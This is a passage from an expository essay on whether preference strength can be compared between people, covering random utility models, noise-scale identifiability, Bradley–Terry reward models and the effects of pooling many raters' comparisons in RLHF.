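Williams argues that people's desires can be compared because their feelings can be. He assumes that everybody's feelings come from the same range, so that there is always a fact about how similar one person's pleasure in a hot chilli is to another's. He likens this to making the same assumption about colour experiences. Someone who doubts that preferences can be compared between people will probably doubt this assumption too. Jevons's example of one mind a thousand times more susceptible than another was already about feeling.

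Still, moving the problem from desires to feelings is some progress. A utility function shows only how a person's preferences compare with one another, whereas a pain seems to have an intensity of its own. If one person's pains and pleasures can be more intense than another's, there is a fact that a comparison of their preferences could describe. Carla and Dev's question would then have an answer even though their choices don't settle it, so List would call it underdetermined rather than indeterminate.

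Williams's account provides no way to find that answer from choices. He designed Bob and Bob* to choose alike, so nobody could tell which was which from their choices alone. Other behaviour might help. Williams thinks that pleasure and displeasure also guide what people do without deliberating, as when somebody who has decided to save his chocolate eats another piece while absorbed in an essay. If so, Bob* may nibble and hum more than Bob. But to infer the strength of their feelings from this, an observer would have to assume that equal pleasures make different people nibble equally, which is a version of List's fixed link.

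### Levels and differences

The comparison between Bob and Bob* also differs from the one that Carla and Dev need. To show the difference, we can give Bob and Bob* some numbers and add a third man, Hal, whose feelings and desires are all twice as strong as Bob's.

| | Run | Walk | Watch television | Preference for running over walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | −1 | −2 | −4 | 1 |
| Bob* | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
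| Hal | −2 | −4 | −8 | 2 |

All three make the same choices, including between gambles. Bob* desires every option 5 points more than Bob does, but he doesn't prefer running to walking any more strongly. If Bob and Bob* each argued with Dev about whether to run or walk, their claims would be equally strong. Hal's claim would be stronger, although he enjoys nothing.

Williams opens his essay with two people deciding whether to walk or run, which is a question about differences, but he tests his theory on a case about levels. His norm could also cover Hal, because if desires have to match feelings in strength, doubling someone's feelings doubles the gaps between their desires. But Hal's case requires a more demanding comparison of feelings than the case of Bob and Bob*. Everyone is familiar with the difference between enjoying a run and hating it, so it is easy to believe that Bob* enjoys it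 and Bob hates it. Since Bob and Hal both dislike running, saying that Hal's preference is twice as strong requires the gap between two of his displeasures to be twice the gap between two of Bob's, and we have no familiar difference to help us judge that.

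## What does a statistical model of choice learn about one person?

Carla and Dev have been consistent so far, and if someone always picks running over walking, her choices don't show whether she prefers it slightly or overwhelmingly. Real people waver, and they tend to waver more between options they like about equally. Suppose Carla chooses between a run and a walk on 100 Saturdays, and runs on 88 of them. On another 100 Saturdays she chooses between a walk and staying home, and walks on 99. We might naturally conclude that her preference for walking over staying home is stronger than her preference for running over walking, and that wavering is evidence of strength that a ranking leaves out.

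### How wavering becomes a probability

A random utility model assumes that a person usually picks what she prefers, and does so more reliably the stronger her preference is. Each time she chooses, the model adds a random amount to the utility of each option, and she picks the option with the higher total. If *ε* stands for the random amount, Carla picks *x* over *y* when

$$u(x)+\varepsilon_x>u(y)+\varepsilon_y$$

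Noise can easily reverse a small gap between two utilities, but it rarely reverses a large one.

To turn the gap into a probability, an analyst has to assume something about how the random amounts vary. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, use the standard assumption, which is that they are independent and follow an extreme value distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve on which a random amount falls below *e* with probability

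$$F(e)=\exp(-\exp(-e/s))$$

where *s* is the noise scale. Let *d* be the gap *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*), and let *f* be the density that goes with *F*. If the random amount for *x* happens to be *e*, Carla picks *x* as long as the random amount for *y* is below *e* + *d*, which has probability *F*(*e* + *d*). Averaging over all values of *e*, and substituting *t* = exp(−*e*/*s*), we get

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f(e)\,F(e+d)\,de=\int_0^\infty e^{-t}\,e^{-t\exp(-d/s)}\,dt=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-d/s)}$$

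This is the logistic formula. It gives the following probabilities:

| Gap divided by noise scale | Probability of picking the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4.6 | 99% |

So Carla's gap between running and walking is 2 times her noise scale, and her gap between walking and staying home is 4.6 times.

The noise can have several sources. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a chess player who is short of time and may move at random. It also describes people who cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are too close, and who make errors if forced to state a preference. Hess and Train attribute the noise partly to what the analyst doesn't know. Some people respond more than others to things the model leaves out, so their choices look more random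 to the researcher, although they may know exactly what they are doing.

Suppose Carla chose between running and walking on 100 Saturdays, and ran on 87 of the 90 dry ones and one of the ten wet ones. An analyst who doesn't record the weather sees 88 runs in 100 and estimates the gap at 2 noise units, while one who does record it estimates the gap on dry days at about 3.4. Carla's preferences are the same in both analyses, but the second estimate is larger because accounting for the weather leaves less noise, which makes each noise unit smaller.

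### Strength divided by noise

If we knew how noisy Carla's choices were, they would show how strong her preferences are. In the first example, running is worth 1 to her and walking 0.5. With a noise scale of 0.25, the formula predicts that she will run 88% of the time. If we triple her utilities and keep the noise the same, it predicts 99.8%. Her choices over a hundred Saturdays would be enough to make one of these hypotheses much better supported than the other, whereas tripling her utilities made no difference when she always chose the option she preferred.

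But her choices don't show the noise scale separately. Suppose one analyst thinks the gap between running and walking is 2 and Carla's noise scale is 1, and another thinks that the gap is 4 and the noise scale is 2. Then

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-2/1)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-4/2)}\approx 0.88$$

The first analyst describes a steady person with a mild preference, and the second an erratic person with a strong one. They will agree about every Saturday to come. Turning the formula round shows why:

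$$\ln\frac{P(x\text{ over }y)}{P(y\text{ over }x)}=\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{s}$$

The left side contains everything we can learn from the choices between *x* and *y*, and it equals a ratio. If we multiply Carla's utilities and her noise scale by the same number, the ratio doesn't change. This is the earlier rescaling argument, except that we now rescale the noise as well as the utilities.

The Bradley–Terry model avoids the ambiguity by setting *s* to 1. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons, and people often use it to rank players from the results of their matches. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) states it in its older form, in which each player has a positive ability *w* and

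$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}$$

If we write each ability as the exponential of a score, the model becomes the logistic formula with a noise scale of 1, so one point of score is one unit of the chooser's own noise.

Reward models are usually trained to score answers so that people's choices between them become as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of such a choice. A user asked several AI systems who the president of South Africa was. One system named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. If a single rater had supplied all the choices, a gap of 2 points between two answers would mean that the rater picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. The gap would not measure how much the rater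 cares which answer they get.

Setting the noise scale to 1 in a model of one person assumes nothing. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, call it just another way of saying that an analyst can estimate only the product of utility and steadiness, where steadiness is the inverse of noise. It becomes a substantive assumption, that Carla and Dev are equally noisy, when somebody compares their scores and reads a point as the same strength of preference in both.

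The model also can't measure the strength of a preference unless people are sometimes inconsistent. If Carla always ran, the best-fitting gap between running and walking would be infinite, and we would learn only which she prefers. Reward models have a similar problem because developers rarely ask a rater the same question many times. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that with one choice per pair, a reward model can estimate strength only by generalising from other comparisons.

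### What the comparisons leave open

If the logistic formula is right and Carla's noise scale is the same for every pair of options, enough choices will determine all her utility differences in noise units, and therefore the ratio of any two differences. They won't determine the zero point of her utility scale or how much utility one noise unit represents.

The model also needs choices that link all of Carla's options. Suppose she chooses many times among running, walking and staying home, and many times among three soups, but never between a soup and one of the other three options. We could add 100 to the scores of all the soups without changing any prediction about the choices she has faced. So we can't say whether she would give up her run for a bowl of chowder. One kind of choice between the two sets, such as chowder or a walk, would link them if she made it often enough.

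Reward models are usually trained on raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't constrain how the score of a poem answering one prompt compares with the score of a recipe answering another. The network may give the poem 5 and the recipe 3, but that difference reflects how the network generalises, since no rater chose between them.

A model's scores are also less reliable when its training comparisons do little to connect the kinds of answers it has to rank. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained reward models on four public datasets and tested them all on general-purpose requests. The models trained on two safety datasets, which had this weakness, put large gaps between the scores of different answers but picked the better answer only about 74% and 75% of the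 time. A model trained on a better-connected dataset put smaller gaps between scores and picked the better answer 78% of the time. The test used another reward model's judgments of which answer was better, so these figures measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of scores. Suppose Carla picks running over walking, walking over swimming and swimming over running, each time with 70% probability. Running would need a higher score than walking, and walking a higher score than swimming, but swimming would also need a higher score than running. Fitting the model still produces scores, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that these are the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real probabilities, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. They also simulated two choosers with the same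 closest scores, only one of whom followed the formula. After about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted model's predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average for the chooser who followed the formula and by 6.6 for the other. The scores themselves were about equally accurate in both cases, so someone who looked only at them would not notice that one chooser had no utilities of the kind the model assumes.

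Even when scores fit well, the ratios between them depend on the assumed shape of the noise. Under the logistic formula, a preference that wins 95% of the time is 3 times as strong as one that wins 73% of the time. If the noise follows a normal distribution instead, it is 2.7 times as strong. It is hard to tell from choices which formula is right. If Carla picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* 73% of the time, the logistic formula predicts that she will pick *x* over *z* 88% of the time, and the normal one predicts 89%.

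### Two units for one person

Carla found a guaranteed walk as good as an even chance of running or staying home, so her choices between gambles put walking exactly halfway between the other two. Her Saturday choices put walking higher. If she prefers running to walking by 2 noise units, and walking to staying home by 4.6, then on a scale from 0 for staying home to 1 for running, walking is at 4.6/6.6, or about 0.7.

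Carla hasn't contradicted herself, because the two methods measure different things. The gambles measure strength of preference only if her attitude to risk doesn't distort her choices, and the frequencies measure it only if her noise scale is the same for both pairs. It may not be the same, since she might easily decide whether to go out but hesitate over how hard to exercise, because that depends on how she slept.

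An analyst can make the scales agree by using a model that adds noise of a constant size to the expected utility of every option, including gambles. Under this model, if Carla were indifferent to the even gamble, she would pick running over walking exactly as often as walking over staying home. Her 88 and 99 would then be strong evidence against the model. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) notes that researchers often add noise to expected utility in this way, but it adds the noise to people's responses instead. It treats choosing between options and putting a value on them as two noisy measures of the same preferences. In its data, if people's preferences are the same in both tasks, their choices must be noisier than their valuations. The amount of noise in a person's responses may therefore depend on how the question is asked.

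The choice of scale matters when an AI system uses the scores to make decisions. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that a system needs to know the strength of people's preferences to decide between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose an assistant is planning Carla's morning. She can take a walk, or she can drive to a running trail that has a 60% chance of being open and go home if it's closed. Using the scores from her Saturdays, the assistant values the trail at 0.6 and the walk at 0.7, so it picks the walk. Carla would have picked the trail, because a 50% chance of a run is as good to her as a certain walk. The assistant estimated the strength of her preferences correctly in noise units, but choosing between a safe option and a risky one requires the other unit.

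### Comparing groups of consumers and travellers

Market researchers met the problem when they compared models that they had fitted to different groups. Suppose that two groups of commuters choose between buses that differ in price and speed, and a random utility model gives these results:

| | Utility of an extra minute | Utility of an extra pound in fare | Value of a minute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
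| Group A | −0.10 | −0.50 | 20p |
| Group B | −0.05 | −0.25 | 20p |

Group B may care as much about time and money as group A but choose twice as noisily, so coefficients half the size don't show that it cares less. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned that marketing researchers generally overlooked this. Coefficients in these models shrink as the variance of the noise grows, so two datasets with different amounts of noise will give coefficients of different sizes even if the same utilities produced both. They proposed a test that allows for a difference in scale before comparing the coefficients.

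The test would help a bus company set its fares. If the coefficients of the two groups differ only by a common multiplier, both groups trade time for money at the same rate, and the company can use that rate. But two interpretations fit this result. Swait and Louviere's is that the groups have the same utilities and different amounts of noise. The other is that group B has weaker preferences and the same amount of noise. The company doesn't need to know which is correct to predict how many passengers it will lose by raising its fares, but somebody deciding which group deserves the faster bus might.

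Later researchers tried to separate differences in noise from differences in taste. According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, some thought much of the variation between consumers was a pure scale effect, with all of a person's coefficients going up or down together because some people choose more randomly than others. The paper introduced a model that allows for both kinds of variation and compared it with simpler models on ten datasets.

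Hess and Train reply that no model can separate the two. They write a person's utility as a weighted sum of an option's attributes, with weights *α*, plus noise divided by that person's steadiness *σ*. Since utility has no units, we can multiply everything by *σ*:

$$\alpha' x+\frac{1}{\sigma}\varepsilon\quad\text{becomes}\quad(\sigma\alpha)'x+\varepsilon$$

An estimate of *σα* doesn't show how much of it is steadiness (*σ*). Hess and Train give the example of people buying efficient appliances. Buyers who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, which raises the correlation between the two coefficients. Other buyers dislike borrowing and want rebates instead, which lowers it. Differences in steadiness raise it again. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would combine all of these effects, and the data don't show how much each contributed. Hess and Rose add that when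 a model with a separate noise term fits better, it may do so only because it allows a more flexible spread of coefficients.

Hess and Rose make an exception for models that tie noise to something measurable about the person or the setting, and for models that use evidence other than choices. Suppose tired shoppers have coefficients half as large as those of rested shoppers. To conclude that tired shoppers' choices are twice as noisy, the analyst has to assume that tiredness makes people choose less carefully but doesn't make them care less about what they buy. That assumption may be false.

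### Separating preferences from mistakes

All these models assume that people are more likely to pick what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer who sees only a person's actions could learn without assuming anything about how well people pursue what they want. They divide a person into a reward function, which plays the role of utilities, and a planner, which turns those utilities into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes.

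Suppose Carla runs every Saturday. She may love running and be good at getting what she wants. She may hate running and be so perverse that she always does what she likes least. Or she may not care about anything and run out of habit. Each hypothesis fits everything she does, and would still fit if we watched her in every possible situation. In general, any reward function is compatible with Carla's behavior, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and does exactly what she does.

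The logistic formula also allows for a perverse Carla. If we reverse the signs of all her utilities and of her noise scale, *d*/*s* stays the same, and so do her choice probabilities. Analysts rule this out by requiring *s* to be positive, which amounts to assuming that she tends to choose what she prefers.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject the perverse hypothesis as needlessly complicated. They measure a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that states it. A program for Carla's real preferences and planner needs only a short addition to reverse both, so the perverse version is about as simple. Some absurd hypotheses are probably even simpler than the truth, because their programs only have to describe what she does and label it optimal. A realistic program has to predict her mistakes and label them as mistakes, which takes many details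 about exactly where and how she goes wrong. For example, in one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seems to have been greater for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, and support this with examples and the failure of past attempts to find a simple theory of human irrationality. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, which has no settled definition. But the reversal argument requires very few assumptions about the language, and it is enough to show that an observer can't use simplicity to determine whether Carla likes running.

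Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They infer that people share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Davidson's principle of charity is a good candidate for such an assumption, and it rules out the perverse Carla. But it doesn't choose between a steady Carla with mild preferences and an erratic Carla with strong ones, because both are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call the freedom to rescale rewards unproblematic, because it doesn't affect one person's ranking. This is true when a machine is helping only Carla, but not when it has to add her utilities to Dev's.

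Later work has found similar gaps under less extreme assumptions. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets a person pay more attention to some comparisons than others and lean towards one option by default. The log-odds of choosing *i* over *j* are then

$$\ell_{ij}=\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j)+\eta_{ij}$$

where *v* is what the person would value on reflection, *β* is attention and *η* is the default. We can choose any values and any amounts of attention, and then set the defaults to make the equation true. Even if there are no defaults, the gap between running and walking could be 0.5 with attention of 4, or 4 with attention of 0.5. Since attention can differ for each pair, any values that put the options in the right order will fit. Choice frequencies then tell us no more than Carla's ranking did. More choices of the same kind or a larger reward model wouldn't help. A prior, which is an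 assumption about which values are likely before seeing the data, would produce an answer, but only by supplying the part that the choices leave out.

When one choice leads to another, different rewards can also explain the same behaviour. Suppose an analyst credits Carla with an extra point for arriving at the park and takes it away when she leaves. If she cares equally about early and late rewards, the total value of any outing that ends at home stays the same, and so does her behaviour. But she now seems to value arriving more and leaving less. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that observers can't rule out such adjustments without restricting the rewards in advance, and that economists and computer scientists use different restrictions because they have different goals.

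People may also still be learning what to choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is guaranteed only to do as well in the long run, on average, as if they had known the best option from the start. Their choices reveal which option they prefer in each situation and, in general, nothing else about their preferences. If the person follows the logistic formula instead, an observer can also estimate how much better one option is than another. But following the formula exactly requires knowing the true value of every option, which is a strong assumption about someone who is still learning.

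*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports that an observer who only watches can't distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one in a suitably rescaled environment. Developers who want to correct for bias therefore have to decide for themselves where it occurs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) corrects for it by adjusting the rationality parameter (the inverse of the noise scale), which developers usually hold fixed. The parameter is lowered for comparisons in which a cognitive bias is likely to distort the rater's judgement, so that those choices count for less. If a rater picks the longer of two answers, for example, the developer has to decide whether the rater wanted more detail or mistook length for quality.

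## What is learned when many people's choices are fitted by one model?

The models so far have described one person's choices at a time. Developers of AI systems usually collect comparisons from many raters, put them in one dataset and fit one set of scores to it, as though a single person had made every choice. Choices in the pooled data can conflict because raters want different things, as well as because individual raters waver.

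*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers, then collect comparisons. When they later use the reward model to adjust the language model, they add a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved after the first stage.

To train the reward model, developers look for scores *r* that make this sum as large as possible:

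$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\ln\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(\text{winner})-r(\text{loser}))\big)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but the sum now includes everyone's comparisons without identifying who made each one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the scores as the utilities of a "mythical" user who best explains all the choices. In general, this user's utilities are not the average of the real users' utilities.

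### Forty percent against sixty percent

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which benefits the richer students a little but harms the poorer ones a lot.

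We can put numbers on a case like this. Suppose answer A explains the grant and answer B covers something else. Forty percent of users prefer A by 5 points, sixty percent prefer B by 2 points, and everybody's noise scale is 1. Users in the minority pick A 99.3% of the time, and users in the majority pick it 11.9% of the time. Overall, the probability that a randomly chosen user picks A is

$$0.4\times 0.993+0.6\times 0.119\approx 0.469$$

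A pooled model fitted to these choices scores B higher than A by ln(0.531/0.469), or about 0.12. But A's average utility is higher than B's by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8.

Pooling goes wrong because it averages people's probabilities of choosing A, which stop rising once a preference is strong. Somebody who prefers A by 5 points already picks it almost every time. If everyone in the minority preferred A by 50 points instead, A would lead by 18.8 in average utility, but B would still lead by 0.11 in the pooled score.

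Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive a formula for this effect. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, and that the differences between the options people compare follow a normal distribution. The pooled scores then point in the direction of a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average over pairs of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's probability of picking one option of a pair over the other. Because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest for somebody who picks each option half the time and close to zero for somebody who almost always picks the same one, the people with the strongest preferences, relative to their noise, count the least. For the choice between A and B, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.007 in the minority and 0.105 in the majority.

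So far we have assumed that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Now suppose the majority's preference for B is twice as strong as we thought, and their choices are twice as noisy.

| Majority's preference for B | Majority's noise scale | A chosen | Pooled score | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 46.9% | B ahead by 0.12 | A ahead by 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 46.9% | B ahead by 0.12 | B ahead by 0.4 |

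The majority still pick A 11.9% of the time, because only the ratio of strength to noise affects their choices. Every dataset is equally probable in both cases, but average utility is now higher for B.

Pooling causes the gap between the pooled score and the 0.8 in the top row. An analyst could correct this error if they knew how often each person picks A and were right to assume equal noise. The gap between 0.8 and −0.4 comes from the lack of a common unit, and no amount of choice data would close it. In the bottom row, the pooled score favours the same answer as average utility only by luck.

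### How pooled training ranks options

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out in 2023 what a pooled model ranks options by. If raters compare every pair of options equally often, the order of the scores is the order of the options' average win rates against all the others. To see why, consider what must be true when the scores fit as well as possible. Raising or lowering the score of an option *x* slightly can't improve the fit, which requires that

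$$\sum_{y\neq x}P(x\text{ over }y)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x)-r(y))\big)}$$

The left side is how often *x* actually wins, added up over its opponents, and the right side is how often the model predicts it will win. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins.

This is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every alternative each voter ranks below it. Apart from the scale, it is also the counting rule that Coakley argued for when we know only people's rankings. Developers who pool comparisons adopt a very similar rule without having to decide on it.

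The rule depends on which alternatives we count, and this affects reward models too. Suppose the company adds a third answer, C, and raters compare each pair equally often. On their own scales, users in the minority give A, B and C utilities of 5, 0 and 3, and users in the majority give them 0, 2 and −3. Everyone likes C less than A. A beats C in 92% of comparisons, while B beats C in only 61%. The best-fitting scores now put A ahead of B by 0.37, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. A different third answer could have put B further ahead instead.

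Siththaranjan and colleagues also found conditions under which the pooled order matches the order of average utilities. Roughly, the two match if people's utilities vary around each option's average in the same way, and independently across options. The grant case doesn't meet this condition, because users differ far more over that answer than over most others. The two orders can differ even if, for every pair, most people prefer the option with the higher average utility. And since some people can get a result they prefer under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, raters who understand the system may have a reason to lie.

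Developers sometimes pool choices made under different instructions, as well as choices made by different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the comparisons about harm scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, and a model trained on both kinds did so for 25.1%. The pooled model was much better at judging helpfulness, but its balance between the two goals depended on how the data were mixed.

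### When mixed choices fit a Bradley–Terry model

The third answer also makes the model's predictions less accurate. The pooled scores imply that a random user will pick A over B 59% of the time, when the real figure is 47%. More data wouldn't help, because no set of scores matches all three win rates.

Pukdee and colleagues give the exact condition for a match. There must be a positive number *h* for each option such that, for every pair that raters compare,

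$$\frac{P(x\text{ over }y)}{P(y\text{ over }x)}=\frac{h(x)}{h(y)}$$

The scores are then the logarithms of these numbers. With three options, the condition implies that the odds of A over B, multiplied by the odds of B over C, equal the odds of A over C. In the example, the first two odds are 0.88 and 1.60, which multiply to 1.4, but the odds of A over C are 12.1. A Bradley–Terry model can fit either group's choices perfectly, but not the mixture of the two.

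Pukdee and colleagues prove that win rates meet the condition if and only if they could have come from drawing winning answers from one distribution and losing answers independently from another. Developers can sometimes arrange this, for example by using one system to write good answers and another to write bad ones. If they make each good answer by editing a bad one, the two aren't independent and the model may not fit.

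When no scores fit people's choices exactly, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that raters compare more often. So the scores of a pooled model can depend on which comparisons the developers chose to collect, even if they collect an unlimited number.

A good fit doesn't show that people agree. With only two options, some scores always fit perfectly, as they did for A and B. Even with many options, people can disagree strongly when the fit is perfect, and Gölz and colleagues use such a case to show how badly pooled training can do.

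### How far pooled training can fall short

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a noise scale that is the same for everyone. The inverse of the noise scale is *β*, so multiplying a utility by *β* gives its size in noise units. If a person would choose an answer with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons, *β* is about 4.6.

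They measure a training method by its distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If we set *β* to 5 in the choice between A and B, the minority give A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, while the majority give A 0 and B 0.4. The average utilities are then 0.4 for A and 0.24 for B. Pooled training picks B, so the best achievable average is 1.67 times the average it achieves.

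Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose *β* is 4.6 and there are many answers, one of which is special. About 19% of people give the special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The other 81% give it 0 and every other answer 0.1. The minority almost always pick the special answer, and the majority pick it slightly less than half the time, so overall it wins half its comparisons. Comparisons between any two of the other answers also split evenly. A Bradley–Terry model with equal scores fits these win rates perfectly, so an analyst can only guess which answer is special. Yet that answer's average utility is about 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

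By making the majority's preference even weaker and their share larger, Gölz and colleagues show that, with one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is 2.34 when *β* is 4.6. If the system is free to give any answer, the distortion of pooled training is at most the square of this number, about 5.5. For large *β*, the worst-case distortion is at least about *β*, twice the unavoidable loss.

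The results are worse when developers limit how far the system may move from its starting behaviour, as they do in practice. Suppose 97% of people value answers X, Y and Z at 1, 0 and 5 noise units, and the other 3% value them at 0, 5 and 0. If raters compare X with Y directly, X wins 71% of the time. But if nearly all the comparisons are with Z, the pooled model scores Y above X. X beats Z 3.2% of the time, while Y beats Z 3.6% of the time because the 3% almost always choose Y over Z.

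This wouldn't matter if the system could switch to Z, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But if the system almost never gives Z at the start and has to stay close to its starting behaviour, training can do little except shift it from X to Y. That makes the system much worse for people on average, because the average utility of X is 0.97 and that of Y is 0.15. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distortion can grow exponentially with *β*. If the two answers that developers choose for each pair are also correlated, the distortion has no upper limit. The same results hold in their setting for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

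Nash learning from human feedback does much better. It uses the win rates directly instead of turning them into scores, and looks for a way of answering, possibly a random mixture, that raters would prefer at least half the time to any other the system is allowed to adopt. This includes the one with the highest average utility, so raters would prefer the method's choice to that one at least half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable 2.34 when *β* is 4.6, even with the limit on how far the system may move.

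These are worst cases, and ordinary datasets may lose much less. The ratios also depend on having a meaningful zero. Adding a constant to everybody's utilities leaves all their choices and preference strengths the same, but moves the ratio of two averages towards 1. More importantly, using a single *β* for everyone assumes that they share a common unit. Gölz and colleagues therefore measure the loss from pooling if a noise unit means the same strength of preference in everyone, but they don't show that it does.

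Gölz and colleagues' results also apply to public leaderboards of language models. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked language model may therefore be considerably less useful to people on average than one ranked below it.

### Why one answer per person isn't enough

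If each user compares A with B once, an analyst learns only that 46.9% of users pick A. The users may be split as in the 40/60 example, or they may all prefer B by 0.12 and waver a great deal. More users would make the 46.9% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which is true. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns from such comparisons can always rank options by their average utility, even with unlimited data.

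A second answer from each person shows whether people disagree. If users were all alike and each answered independently both times, 22% would pick A twice (0.469 × 0.469 ≈ 0.22). In the 40/60 population, 40% would, because most people who picked A the first time belong to the minority and will pick it again. But two answers per person may not show which option has the higher average utility. The table adds a population in which half prefer A by about 2.17 and half prefer B by about 3.16.

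| Population (noise scale 1 for all) | Pick A once | Pick A twice out of two | Pick A three times out of three | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers B by 0.12 | 47% | 22% | 10% | B ahead by 0.12 |
| 40% prefer A by 5, 60% prefer B by 2 | 47% | 40% | 39% | A ahead by 0.8 |
| Half prefer A by 2.17, half prefer B by 3.16 | 47% | 40% | 36% | B ahead by 0.5 |

An analyst needs three answers from each person to distinguish the last two populations. If the analyst also knew there were exactly two kinds of user, three answers each would be enough to work out the size of each group and how often its members pick A.

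People can also link their choices by ranking several options. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify the types of rater in a mixed population, and that this requires rankings of at least three answers. Rankings of A, B and C show whether people who put A above B also tend to put C above B. In the example with three answers, if each user instead compared A with B and C with B separately, 81% of users who pick A over B would also pick C over B, compared with about 1% of users who pick B over A. If everyone were alike, the figure would be 39% in both groups.

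Rankings don't always reveal how people's preferences differ. The comparisons within one person's ranking must be consistent, so they would be linked even if everybody had the same preferences. To tell how much of the link comes from real differences between people, the analyst needs a model of how people rank things. Gölz and colleagues cite earlier work in which even comparisons among larger sets of options fail to identify the mixture of preferences.

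Another approach is to make an assumption about the mixture instead of collecting more data. Aouad and colleagues assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under this assumption, the option that wins most of the comparisons in a pair always has the higher average utility. They propose fitting scores to maximize the number of comparisons in which people chose the higher-scoring option, rather than to match the win rates. This reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% in a test that used simulated people modelled on real users and did not assume symmetry.

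But their assumption fails in the 40/60 example, because the minority's preference for A is 4.2 points above the average of 0.8, while the majority's is 2.8 points below it. Since B wins most comparisons, their method would put B ahead, as ordinary pooling does. It would give the correct answer for the half-and-half population, which is symmetric, but the analyst can't tell from a single answer per person which population is the real one.

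### How many repeated answers are needed

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) ask how many times each person would have to repeat a comparison. They place no restriction on how one person's preferences relate to another's, but they assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same known *β*, and that a person's answers to a repeated comparison are independent of each other.

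If a person picks A with probability *p*, their utility gap in noise units is the logarithm of the odds, which we can write as an infinite sum:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here *p*ᵏ is the probability that the person picks A *k* times in a row, and (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the same probability for B. An analyst can estimate the average of each term by counting how many people do each. With *d* answers from each person, the analyst can estimate the first *d* terms and must leave out the rest.

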